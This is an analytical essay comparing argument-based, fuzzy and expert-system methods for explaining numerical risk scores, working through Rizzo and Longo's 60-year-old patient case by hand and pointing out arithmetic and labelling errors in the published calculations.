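# Whether arguments explain numerical decisions better than fuzzy rules or expert systems

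## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

Explainable artificial intelligence is research into methods that let people understand how a computer program arrives at its output. Part of the field concerns programs whose output is a number, such as an elderly patient's risk of dying or the mental workload of a task on a scale from 0 to 100. Developers can build such a program by training a statistical model on past cases, or by asking an expert for rules, exceptions to those rules and preferences among them. The rules, exceptions and preferences make up a knowledge base, which a program can use to calculate a number in several ways. An expert system applies the rules to the facts of a case and combines their conclusions. A fuzzy system works similarly, but lets a term such as "high cholesterol" be true to a degree between 0 and 1. An argument-based system treats each rule as an argument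 that other arguments can defeat, and calculates the number from the arguments that survive.

Lucas Rizzo and Luca Longo, computer scientists at what is now Technological University Dublin, have argued since 2018 that argument-based systems are easier to explain than fuzzy-rule systems or expert systems.

### What Rizzo and Longo claim

In *A Qualitative Investigation of the Degree of Explainability of Defeasible Argumentation*, Rizzo and Longo started from a clinician's rules linking 51 biomarkers (measurable signs of health, such as cholesterol or iron in the blood) to levels of risk, such as "if cholesterol is high, then the risk of death is extremely high". They built a fuzzy system and an argument-based system from these rules, and followed the data of one randomly chosen patient through both.

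Rizzo and Longo's case is mostly about vocabulary. They write that the argument-based system uses the clinician's own terms at every step except the one that settles conflicts between arguments. The fuzzy system needs membership functions, mathematical curves that give the degree to which, for example, a particular iron level counts as "high". Defining these curves takes extra work that they describe as "not common in human reasoning". Defuzzification, the step that turns the combined output of the fuzzy rules into one number, requires more mathematics. A clinician who wants to extend the argument-based system only has to write another premise and conclusion.

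The argument-based system also turns the clinician's words into numbers. "High cholesterol" enters it as a cut-off, a reading of 6.19 or above. At the end, the system gives each risk level a value between 0 and 100 and averages the values of the surviving arguments. Rizzo and Longo regard an average as intuitive, which seems fair, but someone still had to pick the values that go into it. The two methods differ mainly in how much mathematics the translation takes and how strange it looks to a clinician. Rizzo and Longo acknowledge that an argument-based system could also become hard to follow if it had many arguments or a more complicated way of settling conflicts.

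They reached this verdict themselves by working through a checklist of six properties. They did not ask clinicians or patients to follow either calculation, and they noted that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet studied empirically how well these methods explain decisions.

Supporters of argumentation also say that it resembles human thought. *Examining the Modelling Capabilities of Defeasible Argumentation and non-Monotonic Fuzzy Reasoning* (Longo, Rizzo and Dondio, 2020) describes computational models of argument as inspired by human reasoning. In a workshop talk on explaining AI models, Rago (2025) recommended argumentation for its "human-like nature".

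### Rules, arguments and attacks

An if-then rule has premises and a conclusion. In deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. Experts' rules rarely work like that, because most of them have exceptions. A program that uses them needs defeasible reasoning (also called non-monotonic reasoning in computer science), in which new information can force the program to withdraw an earlier conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces the study of such reasoning back to Aristotle, and describes a good defeasible argument as one whose premises support its conclusion but don't guarantee it.

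In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock gives the example of someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then says that some swans are not white, so the person gives up the conclusion. Then Simon, whom the person considers very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. This removes the reason for believing Herbert and restores the original conclusion, even though Simon has offered no evidence about swans.

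An argument consists of premises and the conclusion they give a reason to accept, and there are three arguments here. One argument attacks another if accepting the first counts against the second. Herbert's testimony attacks the conclusion that all swans are white, so Pollock calls it a rebutting defeater. Simon's remark is an undercutting defeater because it attacks the step from "Herbert says so" to "it is so". Once Simon's remark has defeated Herbert's testimony, the argument about white swans stands again, which is called reinstatement. Computer scientists draw arguments as points in a graph and attacks as arrows, and they call the procedure that decides which arguments to accept a semantics.

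The clinician's knowledge base contains undercutting attacks of the same kind. Under one rule, anticoagulant use indicates medium risk, but an exception cancels that rule for patients without cardiovascular disease. The exception is not evidence that these patients are at low risk.

Pollock gives less support to the idea that these programs think as people do. He called the theories of defeasible reasoning that AI researchers had produced since the early 1980s mathematically sophisticated but epistemologically naive. He thought they could not be right as accounts of human cognition, because people use kinds of defeasible reasoning that the theories cannot accommodate. He was not discussing the Dublin systems, and a program can be easy to follow without being a good model of the mind. Still, the usual appeals to human-like reasoning establish only that people make exceptions to their rules,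 not that they handle exceptions the way a given program does.

### Three comparisons that often run together

The strength of the claim depends on what arguments are compared with. Against fuzzy rules, the point about vocabulary has some force, but defenders of fuzzy rules have a good reply. Words like "high" have no exact boundary. A cut-off at 6.19 puts patients with cholesterol readings of 6.18 and 6.20 in different classes, while a fuzzy rule can let the effect of cholesterol grow gradually. Rizzo and Longo themselves grant that fuzzy reasoning stays close to the expert's language for most of the process and that people can generally understand it.

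The point about vocabulary does not apply to the comparison with expert systems. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Inferential Capacity of Defeasible Argumentation*, Rizzo and Longo (2020) built expert systems that estimate mental workload from questionnaire answers. Each of the expert's terms stands for a range of numbers, much as in an argument-based system, without membership functions. The program drops any rule to which an exception applies. If arguments are easier to explain than these rules, the reason must be how they handle conflict.

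Rizzo, Verda and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Integration of Data-Driven Rule Generation and Computational Argumentation*, argue that a graph of arguments is more explainable than a list of rules, because every argument ends up accepted, rejected or undecided and a reader can look up which other arguments were responsible. They compared argument-based models with a standard procedure that adds up the weights of the rules behind each possible answer and picks the answer with the larger total. However, they write that explainability and interpretability were "not quantitatively measured but only deemed ideal", and they suggest user studies to measure them. Their experiments involved yes-or-no classifications, so even the measured results bear only indirectly on numerical scores. Longo, Berretta and colleagues (2025), in *Computational argumentation and automatic rule-generation for explainable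 data-driven modeling*, extend the method to problems with more than two classes. They object that researchers often consider rules one by one, with little attention to how they interact, and say that argumentation can "support justifiability".

Rizzo and Longo point out in the workload study that doctors need to see the reasoning and the causes behind a machine's decision. An expert system can also show these, by listing the rules it applied and the exceptions that removed others. Where few rules conflict, it is not obvious what a graph of attacks would add.

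Then there are opaque numerical models, whose workings people cannot readily follow. Rizzo and Longo suggest, as an intuition, that methods based on experts' knowledge are intrinsically more interpretable than methods based on data. This is plausible, but it favours fuzzy rules and expert systems as much as arguments, so it doesn't help anyone choose among the three. Interpretability also doesn't fully depend on whether a model comes from experts or data. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) lists decision trees and Bayesian networks, which are graphs of probabilities, as well-known examples of models that need no separate explanation method, and programs can learn both from data. The rules in the 2024 experiments also came from data. A short rule is readable whatever its source, but an expert's knowledge base might not be if it contains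 thousands of interacting rules.

### What an explanation of a number can do

Suppose a program gives a patient a risk score of 60 out of 100. An explanation of that score could do any of these things:

- show how the program calculated 60, step by step;
- say which inputs mattered most, for instance blood pressure (feature attribution);
- say what would have changed the score, for instance a lower cholesterol reading (a counterfactual explanation);
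- give reasons why 60 is the right score for this patient (a justification).

Rizzo and colleagues stress that argumentation can show step by step how a system reached its output. Expert systems can do this too, as can fuzzy systems if the reader is willing to follow the mathematics. Their more distinctive point is that the rejected arguments show why the program did not reach some other result. That is useful, but it falls short of a counterfactual explanation. A patient who learns that an argument for low risk was defeated by a stronger one still does not know how far the score would fall if their cholesterol came down. Finding out requires changing the input and running the program again. Rizzo and colleagues suggest a similar exercise, in which a person adds, changes or removes arguments and sees how the result changes.

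A justification is different in kind from the rest, as an example that Rizzo and Longo cite in their 2018 comparison shows. A model trained on patient records predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for people who also had asthma. Asthma in fact raises the risk, but the asthmatic patients in the records had died less often because they had received more intrusive treatment. A perfectly accurate account of the model's calculation would have shown that asthma lowered the score, but it would not have given a doctor any reason to send an asthmatic patient home. Experts' rules can fail in the same way, since a program can accurately display the rule it used even when the rule is bad.

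### Faithful and persuasive explanations

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what determined the output. An explanation is persuasive if it leads people to accept the output. If the score of 60 came mainly from an obscure blood test, but the program cited the patient's smoking because patients find smoking convincing, the explanation might persuade nearly everyone and still be false.

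Advocates of argumentation sometimes count persuasiveness among its merits. Confalonieri (2025), writing about AI and law, credits a 2021 survey by Vassiliades and colleagues with showing that argumentative reasoning can produce "transparent, interactive, and persuasive explanations". Persuasiveness is fine in a faithful explanation, but it makes the error in an unfaithful one harder to catch.

Whether an argument-based explanation is faithful depends a lot on whether the arguments are used to calculate the result or added afterwards. Rizzo and Longo's systems calculate with the arguments themselves, so a complete record of the arguments is faithful by construction, although a shortened version for a patient might leave out something that mattered. Other researchers add the arguments afterwards. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* describes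 natural-language explanations that a program builds from the output of other explanation methods. *A Novel Human-Centred Evaluation Approach and an Argument-Based Method* describes an argument-based representation of a model that a machine had already learned. In both cases the arguments describe a separate calculation, and somebody has to check that the description is accurate. *Computational argumentation*, a collection edited by Kakas, Michael and Dietz (2024), includes a paper on this problem, which discusses how to achieve "descriptive accuracy" in explanations, a notion close to faithfulness.

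### Evidence that would confirm or refute the claim

A fair test would apply each method to the same knowledge base and the same cases, with similar accuracy, and show the explanations to people who would use the score. It would then give them a task that requires understanding the score, such as predicting it for a new patient, saying which change in the data would lower it, or looking for a mistake planted in the rules. Ratings of clarity and trust are easier to collect, but a persuasive explanation would be rated highly even if it misrepresented how the method reached the score.

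The claim would have real support if people performed better at such tasks with arguments than with fuzzy rules, and a separate check found that the stated reasons matched the calculation. It would also need a similar result against expert-system rules, because the advantage in vocabulary over fuzzy rules does not carry over to them. The claim would be in doubt if people did equally well with every method, or if the advantage disappeared once the fuzzy system's explanation had equally plain words and an equally good diagram, since the difference would then be due to presentation. The patient in the 2018 comparison triggered 14 rules, and success at that scale might not extend to a case that triggers a hundred.

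*A Novel Human-Centred Evaluation Approach and an Argument-Based Method* reports an experiment close to the kind needed to test the claim. One group of people worked with an argument-based representation and another with a decision tree, and a questionnaire measured how explainable each was. A decision tree is a demanding comparison because researchers consider trees naturally transparent. But it is not a fuzzy system, so the experiment cannot settle the comparison Rizzo and Longo began with.

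## Calculating a risk score from expert rules and from fuzzy rules

Rizzo and Longo randomly picked a 60-year-old woman with high-grade hypertension, very high cholesterol and no cardiovascular disease. She was one of 93 elderly patients at a European primary-care hospital, and she was still alive five years after her tests. Her case can be worked through by hand. An expert system and a fuzzy system can start from the same rules about her, but they handle exceptions and readings close to a cut-off differently.

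### Her readings and the rules that apply

*Mortality risk factors in community dwelling elderly* (Rizzo, Majnaric and Longo, 2018) contains the knowledge base behind the case. The knowledge base includes the clinician's notes on each biomarker and a list that matches phrases in the notes to risk levels. For example, "may be protective" became no risk, and "major cause of mortality" became extremely high risk. It also includes two kinds of exception, which are contradictions, the conditions under which the program should not use a certain biomarker, and preferences, which determine which of two biomarkers to use when both apply.

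The woman's readings activate 14 rules, two contradictions and six preferences. The table gives each risk level a value from 0 to 100. The last column shows how true the fuzzy system rates the condition before it applies any exceptions.

| Rule | Her reading | Condition | Risk level (value) | Exception | Degree of truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | HDL cholesterol 2.06 | above 1.0 | none (0) | – | 1 |
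| R2 | Antinuclear antibodies 36.8 | above 32 | low (25) | R10 | 0.01 |
| R3 | Waist-to-hip ratio 0.88 | above 0.8 and female | low (25) | low insulin | 0.25 |
| R4 | Age 60 | 60 to 65 | low (25) | R5 | 0.17 |
| R5 | Hypertension | yes | extremely high (100) | – | 1 |
| R6 | HbA1c 4.17 | above 3.8 | low (25) | – | 0.008 |
| R7 | Anticoagulant use | yes | medium (50) | no cardiovascular disease | 1 |
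| R8 | Total cholesterol 8.7 | 6.19 or above | extremely high (100) | – | 0.92 |
| R9 | Monocytes 11.7% | above 8.6% | medium (50) | – | 1 |
| R10 | C-reactive protein 3.8 | above 3 | high (75) | – | 1 |
| R11 | Lymphocytes 53.6% | above 40% | medium (50) | – | 0.76 |
| R12 | White-cell count 6.94 | above 6.5 and female | medium (50) | R9, R10, R11 | 1 |
| R13 | Serum iron 23.6 | above 18 | low (25) | – | 0.25 |
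| R14 | Body mass index 26.68 | 26 to 29 | medium (50) | R3 | 0.45 |

HbA1c is a marker of average blood sugar, C-reactive protein is a marker of inflammation, and monocytes and lymphocytes are types of white blood cell. Her insulin reading is 8.6, and the rules count anything up to 12.26 as low.

The cut-offs for antinuclear antibodies, monocytes and iron in these conditions are quartiles of the data set, so "high iron" only means that a patient is in the top quarter of this group. The woman's iron and monocyte readings are both within the laboratory's normal ranges, as given in the knowledge base (11 to 32 for iron, 2 to 12% for monocytes).

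### The expert system's score

The 2018 comparison did not include an expert system, so the following calculation is an illustration. It scores this patient using the procedure from Rizzo and Longo's 2020 study of mental workload.

The program checks every condition against the data and activates all the rules and exceptions that hold. It then discards any rule that has at least one active exception against it. For this patient it discards R2, R3, R4, R7, R12 and R14. It averages the values of the other eight:

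(0 + 100 + 25 + 100 + 50 + 75 + 50 + 25) / 8 = 425 / 8 = 53.1

The body-mass rule, R14, is discarded because of its only exception, R3, even though low insulin has already cancelled R3. This follows the procedure in the workload study, where a discarded rule can still cancel another. In the study's worked example, one rule infers a low workload from low frustration and another infers a high workload from high mental demand. The two rules contradict each other and the program discards both, which could not happen if a rule had to survive in order to cancel another. An argument-based system would reinstate the body-mass rule.

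Averaging can make a risk factor lower the risk score, and a doctor who followed this calculation might still not notice. The clinician's notes describe raised HbA1c as possibly detrimental to healthy ageing, so R6 assigns it a low risk, worth 25. Without R6, the other seven rules would average 400 / 7 = 57.1. The woman's score is therefore four points lower than it would be if her blood sugar were normal. R13 has the same effect for her iron.

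The clinician presumably meant that high HbA1c adds a little to a patient's risk, but averaging treats "low risk" as evidence that the patient is fairly safe. Any method that ends with an average would have this problem, including Rizzo and Longo's argument-based system. People can easily follow this calculation, but it still treats the evidence wrongly.

### The fuzzy system's score

The fuzzy system first calculates how true each condition is by rescaling the readings to a range from 0 to 100 and applying a membership function to each one. *A Comparative Study of Defeasible Argumentation and Non-monotonic Fuzzy Reasoning* (Rizzo, Majnaric and Longo, 2018), which uses the same knowledge base, reports that the clinician defined membership functions for 21 of the 45 biomarkers in its models. Conditions on the other biomarkers are either true or false, as in an expert system. Eight of this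 woman's 14 rules involve a fuzzy condition.

The two systems differ most for readings near a cut-off. Her HbA1c is only slightly above 3.8, so the fuzzy system gives R6 a degree of truth of 0.008, while the expert system gives R6 the same weight in the average as her hypertension. At 60, she is at the edge of the 60-to-65 age group, so the fuzzy system gives her a degree of membership of 0.17.

When a rule has two conditions, the program combines their degrees. Rizzo and Longo tried three versions of fuzzy logic. For "and", Zadeh's version takes the smaller of the two degrees and the product version multiplies them. The Łukasiewicz version adds them and subtracts 1, with a minimum of 0. R3 requires a high waist-to-hip ratio (0.25) and a female patient (1). All three versions give 0.25 for this rule.

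**Exceptions.** Ordinary fuzzy systems have no way to handle exceptions, so Rizzo and Longo borrowed one from possibility theory, a mathematical theory of uncertainty. The theory gives every proposition two numbers between 0 and 1. The possibility of a proposition is the extent to which the data fail to refute it, and its necessity is the extent to which the data support it. Rizzo and Longo set every possibility to 1 and use the degree of truth as the necessity, so only the necessity makes a difference. If the propositions Q1 to Qn refute a proposition A, the program updates the necessity of A as follows:

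Nec(A) = min(Nec(A), 1 − Nec(Q1), …, 1 − Nec(Qn))

The anticoagulant rule, R7, starts at 1 but falls to min(1, 1 − 1) = 0 because the woman definitely has no cardiovascular disease. R2, R4 and R12 also fall to 0 because each has an exception that is fully true.

With fuzzy rules, the insulin exception has no effect on the waist-to-hip rule, although it removed that rule completely in the expert system. "Low insulin" is true to a degree of 0.57, so the waist-to-hip rule becomes min(0.25, 1 − 0.57) = min(0.25, 0.43) = 0.25. R3 in turn has no effect on the body-mass rule, because min(0.45, 1 − 0.25) is still 0.45.

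This is hard to justify to a clinician. If the waist-to-hip rule had started at 1, the same insulin reading would have cut it to 0.43. The exception therefore weakens the rule only when the rule is strong. Someone who thinks that low insulin makes the waist-to-hip ratio unreliable would probably expect it to weaken the rule in both cases. Multiplying 0.25 by 0.43 would do that, but the designer would then have to justify choosing multiplication.

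The program also has to update the rules in order, starting with exceptions that nothing refutes and then moving to the rules they refute, so that it computes the final degree of R3 before applying it to R14. This order is impossible if two rules refute each other. The clinician's knowledge base has no such loops, but the workload example above does.

**Grouping.** The program uses fuzzy "or" to combine all the rules that support the same risk level. Zadeh's version takes the largest degree of truth. The Łukasiewicz version adds the degrees, up to a maximum of 1, and the product version combines each pair of degrees a and b into a + b − ab. The next table shows the results calculated from the printed degrees of truth.

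| Risk level | Degrees of truth after exceptions | Zadeh | Łukasiewicz | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | R1: 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Low | R2: 0, R3: 0.25, R4: 0, R6: 0.008, R13: 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Medium | R7: 0, R9: 1, R11: 0.76, R12: 0, R14: 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High | R10: 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Extremely high | R5: 1, R8: 0.92 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two of these numbers, both for low risk, differ from the published ones. Rizzo and Longo report 0.59 under Łukasiewicz and 0.49 under the product version, but their own degrees of truth give 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.008 = 0.508 and 1 − (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.992) = 0.442. The differences are too large to come from rounding. A degree of about 0.085 for the HbA1c rule would produce roughly the published figures, so the printed 0.008 may have an extra zero. They also list the lymphocyte rule at 0.76 before the exceptions and at 1 afterwards, although nothing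 refutes it and the formula cannot raise a degree. This does not change the result, because the monocyte rule already puts medium risk at 1.

These arithmetic errors are weak evidence against fuzzy logic, since adding three numbers is no harder than averaging eight. But a reader can find them only by redoing the calculations.

The grouping step removes most of the fuzziness. Four of the five risk levels are exactly 1, each because of a rule whose condition is either true or false. Her cholesterol's degree of 0.92 adds nothing to the 1 from hypertension.

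**Defuzzification.** Each risk level also has a membership function on the scale from 0 to 100. The functions for low, medium and high risk are triangles, and those for no risk and extremely high risk are sloping lines at the two ends of the scale. The program combines these shapes according to the degrees in the table and calculates a single number from the result.

One method, the mean of maxima, averages the points where the combined shape is highest. For this patient, these are the peaks for no, medium, high and extremely high risk, so the score is (0 + 50 + 75 + 100) / 4 = 56.25 under all three logics. The average excludes low risk because its degree is below 1.

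The centroid method finds the shape's centre of gravity, the point along the scale where it would balance if cut out of cardboard. It gives 54.12 with Zadeh's logic, 51.10 with Łukasiewicz and 51.77 with the product version. Only the low-risk degree differs among the three, and the score falls as that degree rises. As in the expert system, more evidence of a low but real risk oddly makes the patient look safer. If the degrees of 0.51 and 0.44 are the right ones, interpolating between the published scores suggests that the Łukasiewicz and product scores should be about 51.6 and 52.2.

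The centroid is the step that best supports Rizzo and Longo's complaint about mathematics, because nobody is likely to calculate it in their head and checking it requires the exact shapes of the membership functions. But fuzzy systems do not have to use it. Rizzo and Longo mention in the workload study that each rule in a Takagi-Sugeno fuzzy system produces a number directly, so there is no defuzzification. The designer only has to decide how to weight the numbers. Suppose the program weights the value of each of this patient's rules by the rule's degree of truth after exceptions. The weighted values add up to 390.2 and the weights to 6.638, so the score is 58.8. This calculation is barely harder to follow than an ordinary average, and her cholesterol now affects the score.

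### Which choices an expert could defend

Both systems depend on choices made before any patient's data went in. The clinician has good reasons for some of these choices, but others are technical decisions that medical knowledge does not settle.

| Choice | What the designers chose | Could a clinician defend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk level for each biomarker | Levels based on phrases in the clinician's notes | Yes, at least the order of the levels |
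| Cut-offs | Published thresholds for some biomarkers, quartiles of the data for others | Yes for published thresholds, less so for quartiles |
| Exceptions | For example, low insulin cancels a high waist-to-hip ratio | Yes |
| Numbers for the risk levels | 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 | The order, but not the equal spacing |
| Membership functions (fuzzy only) | Curves for 21 of 45 biomarkers | The general shape, but hardly the exact slope |
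| Effect of a partly true exception (fuzzy only) | The minimum formula | No |
| Type of fuzzy logic (fuzzy only) | Zadeh, Łukasiewicz or product | No |
| Final combination | An average in the expert system, and the centroid or mean of maxima in the fuzzy system | Only by judging whether the scores make sense |

The fuzzy system requires more choices, and a clinician cannot defend most of the extra ones. This seems to me a better argument against it than its unfamiliar vocabulary.

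The expert system also depends on arbitrary choices, which can change the score by several points. The 2018 comparison reduces the published knowledge base's seven risk levels to five and raises hypertension and high cholesterol from high to extremely high risk. With seven evenly spaced levels, the expert system's score for this patient would be 50.0 instead of 53.1.

How the surviving values are combined matters even more. In their other 2018 study, Rizzo and colleagues' argument-based models used the risk level with the most support and averaged the tied levels if there was a tie, rather than averaging all the surviving values. Applying this method to the eight rules that survive in the expert system gives a three-way tie between low, medium and extremely high risk, so the score becomes (25 + 50 + 100) / 3 = 58.3. Rizzo and colleagues acknowledge that there are no correct values for the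 risk levels. The woman's survival doesn't help to choose among these scores, since none of them is a probability of death.

Written rules have the advantage that a clinician can challenge them individually. For instance, the notes in the knowledge base link higher mortality to a *decreased* percentage of lymphocytes, yet R11 assigns medium risk to a percentage above 40. The clinician may have had another reason for R11, but anyone who compares the rule with the notes can ask about it. Both systems have this advantage because they use the same rules.

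Membership functions are harder to challenge, and they can matter a lot. In *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner*, Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025) tested a program that learns fuzzy rules from data, once with standard membership functions for "low", "medium" and "high", and once with functions adjusted to separate the classes better. On one artificial data set, the adjustment raised accuracy from 59.9% to 83.7%. On three of the other nine, accuracy did not change, and on two it fell slightly. So the words in the rules can stay the same while their meaning shifts enough to change many of the answers. The adjustment kept the terms in their natural order, but Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues warn that in some other systems the learned functions lose their linguistic meaning.

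A fuzzy system also avoids sharp cut-offs only for variables that have a membership function, and C-reactive protein has none in the clinician's knowledge base. If this woman's reading dropped from 3.1 to 2.9, R10 would no longer apply and R2 would no longer have an exception. The expert system's score would fall from 53.1 to 46.9, and the fuzzy score, calculated by the mean of maxima, would fall just as far, from 56.25 to 50.

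### Translating fuzzy rules into ordinary ones

A fuzzy system that only has to choose among a few classes gives as definite an answer as any other program. Fernandez-Peralta, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2025), in *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers*, used this fact to translate fuzzy rules into ordinary "crisp" rules that always give the same answer. Their method applies to systems in which the rule with the highest degree of truth decides the class.

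Their first example has two measurements and three fuzzy rules:

- if the first measurement is low, choose class 0;
- if the second measurement is high, choose class 1;
- if the first measurement is high, choose class 2.

The first measurement counts as fully low up to 1.12, and the degree to which it is low falls to 0 at 4.96. The second starts to count as high at 1.19 and is fully high at 3.88. If the measurements are 3 and 2, the first is low to a degree of 0.51 and the second is high to a degree of 0.30, so the program chooses class 0. If the first measurement is 4 instead, it is low only to a degree of 0.25, and the program chooses class 1. In both cases the first measurement is somewhat low and the second somewhat high, so a reader can't tell from the wording of the rules which class the program will choose.

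The translation makes this explicit with six crisp rules. One applies when the first measurement is below 4.96 and the second is above 1.19, and it chooses class 0 if the degree to which the first is low is at least the degree to which the second is high. The crisp version therefore still compares degrees of truth, and a reader needs the membership functions to apply it.

N fuzzy rules can require up to N × 2^(N−1) crisp ones, because any combination of fuzzy rules might apply in some region, and any rule in that combination might win there. For eight rules the limit is 1,024. On a vehicle data set, eight fuzzy rules turned into 686 crisp rules, or 104,102 when Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues required every rule to cover a box-shaped region. On an iris flower data set, four fuzzy rules turned into only four crisp ones. The number of fuzzy rules is therefore a poor guide to how complicated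 the system's behaviour is.

Eight fuzzy rules are easier to understand than 686 ordinary ones, because explaining a single decision only requires calculating eight degrees of truth and finding the largest. The figure of 686 matters to someone who wants to know how the system behaves in general, such as a regulator looking for groups of patients whom it treats badly. Fuzzy rules can also be too inaccurate to justify their compactness. The eight fuzzy rules classified 44% of the vehicles correctly, while an established program for learning crisp rules reached 68% with 16 rules.

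The translation does not carry over directly to the mortality score. The Dublin fuzzy system combines all its rules into a score that can vary continuously, and no finite list of crisp rules with fixed conclusions can reproduce that score. But a doctor who has to act on the score will usually need a threshold. Rizzo and colleagues tried a range of thresholds to separate predicted deaths from predicted survivals. With any threshold, two patients with almost identical readings can get opposite predictions, as they can with crisp rules.

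## Calculating the same score from arguments that defeat one another

The argument-based system starts from the same 14 rules for the same 60-year-old woman and gives her 52.8, against 53.1 from the expert system. The whole difference comes from her body mass index. The clinician prefers the waist-to-hip ratio to body mass index, but also says not to use the ratio when insulin is low. The expert system therefore drops both measures, while the argument-based system goes back to body mass index.

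### Longo's five layers

Rizzo and Longo follow a scheme that Longo described in a 2016 book chapter. It divides the work into five layers.

| Layer | Task | Result for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Arguments | Turn the expert's rules into arguments | 14 arguments with true premises |
| 2. Attacks | Define which arguments attack which | Eight attacks, from two contradictions and six preferences |
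| 3. Evaluation of attacks | Decide which attacks succeed | All eight |
| 4. Acceptance | Decide which arguments to accept | Nine arguments that support a risk level |
| 5. Accrual | Combine the accepted arguments into one number | An average of 52.8 |

An argument in the first layer looks just like one of the expert system's rules, and its premises are likewise either true or false.

Besides rebutting and undercutting attacks, the second layer can contain undermining attacks, which target a premise. In an example from Longo and colleagues, one argument concludes that X has a low risk of cholesterol because X drinks little soda. A second argument undermines the first by concluding from a blood pressure test that X drinks a lot of soda. Rizzo and Longo (2022) point out in *Comparing and extending the use of defeasible argumentation with quantitative data* that these distinctions can help people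 build and explain a knowledge base but do not affect the later calculation.

The distinctions can also show that a rule is vague. The knowledge base says that low insulin implies a low waist-to-hip ratio. Taken literally, this would undermine a premise, but the woman's ratio was measured at 0.88, and her insulin can't change that. Rizzo and Longo treat the rule as an undercutting attack, roughly meaning that a high ratio is not a useful sign in someone with low insulin. Only the clinician could say whether the rule was meant that way.

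In the third layer, the 2018 system counts an attack in full if the premises of both arguments are true. Designers can also give arguments different strengths, so that an attack fails if the attacker is weaker than its target.

### Deciding which arguments to accept

The fourth layer relies on a theory that Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, summed up with an old saying: "The one who has the last word laughs best". Dung defines an argumentation framework as a pair:

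AF = (AR, attacks)

AR is a set of arguments, and "attacks" is a set of pairs (A, B) in which A attacks B. The theory does not represent what the arguments are about. The program accepts or rejects the cholesterol argument based only on its position in the graph of attacks, not on the quality of the medical evidence for it.

Dung's definition of the grounded extension, the set of arguments that grounded semantics accepts, needs two other ideas:

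- An argument A is acceptable with respect to a set S if, for every argument that attacks A, some member of S attacks that attacker. In other words, S defends A.
- F(S) is the set of all arguments that are acceptable with respect to S.

The grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S. With a finite number of arguments, a program can find it by starting from the empty set and applying F until nothing changes. Rizzo and Longo's version of the algorithm has these steps:

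1. Accept every argument that has no attackers. If there are none, leave all the arguments undecided and stop.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers are all among the rejected ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until step 3 adds nothing new.
5. Leave any remaining arguments undecided.

The woman's graph contains the 14 arguments and two exceptions, "no cardiovascular disease" and "low insulin", which attack arguments but do not support any risk level. The attacks below follow from the clinician's contradictions and preferences.

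| Attacker | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No cardiovascular disease | Anticoagulant use | Rejected |
| Low insulin | Waist-to-hip ratio | Rejected |
| C-reactive protein | Antinuclear antibodies | Rejected |
| Hypertension | Age | Rejected |
| C-reactive protein, monocytes and lymphocytes | White-cell count | Rejected |
| Waist-to-hip ratio | Body mass index | Accepted, because its only attacker is rejected |

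In the first round, the program accepts the two exceptions and the eight arguments that have no attackers. It then rejects the five targets in the upper rows of the table. It accepts the body-mass argument in the second round, a case of reinstatement, and makes no changes in the third.

The last layer leaves out the two exceptions and averages the values of the other accepted arguments. In the order HDL cholesterol, hypertension, body mass index, HbA1c, total cholesterol, monocytes, C-reactive protein, lymphocytes and iron, this gives:

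(0 + 100 + 50 + 25 + 100 + 50 + 75 + 50 + 25) / 9 = 475 / 9 = 52.8

Rizzo and Longo print 52.7, apparently because they cut off the decimals instead of rounding. In their 2022 study they call such averages simplistic.

Calculating the score this way takes only slightly more work than the expert system's calculation, and far less than finding a centroid. But Dung acknowledged that one can't formally prove such a theory of acceptance correct, only support it with convincing examples. Following the steps correctly doesn't guarantee that a doctor would accept the same arguments.

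### How much reinstatement matters

Reinstating the body-mass argument adds 50 to the expert system's total of 425 and one to its count of eight values, which lowers the score by about a third of a point. The effect is small because 50 is close to the average of the other values. The score would have risen to 525 / 9 = 58.3 if the reinstated argument had supported extremely high risk, or fallen to 425 / 9 = 47.2 if it had supported no risk.

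The medical case for reinstatement is stronger than the numerical case. A preference for the waist-to-hip ratio justifies ignoring body mass index only when the ratio is usable. The expert system discards both, which leaves it with no information about the woman's weight or shape, and the clinician presumably did not intend that.

However, the result depends on where the designer starts one arrow. Rizzo and Longo write the attack on the body-mass argument as starting from the premises "ratio above 0.8 and female". These premises are still true after low insulin has defeated the waist-to-hip argument that uses them. In the 2022 study, the premises of some attacks are separate points in the graph. If the designer did the same here, nothing would attack the premises, so they would defeat the body-mass argument and the score would go back to 53.1. The published result requires the arrow to start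 from the waist-to-hip argument itself, though a clinician might describe both graphs in the same words.

### Two wrong labels

Two of the eight attacks that Rizzo and Longo list do not match the clinician's preferences. The clinician prefers C-reactive protein to antinuclear antibodies, and the waist-to-hip ratio to body mass index. But attack UA4 goes from C-reactive protein to argument 2, which is body mass index, and UA5 goes from the waist-to-hip ratio to argument 14, which is iron. Among the fuzzy rules, number 2 is antinuclear antibodies and number 14 is body mass index, so Rizzo and Longo probably copied the numbers from there.

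Under the printed labels, C-reactive protein defeats the body-mass argument, and nothing attacks the argument from antinuclear antibodies. The attack on iron fails because low insulin still defeats the waist-to-hip argument. The antinuclear antibody argument, worth 25, therefore replaces the body-mass argument, worth 50, and the score is 450 / 9 = 50.0. The published list of accepted arguments includes body mass index and iron but not antinuclear antibodies, so Rizzo and Longo must have used the correct attacks in the calculation and made the mistake only in the labels.

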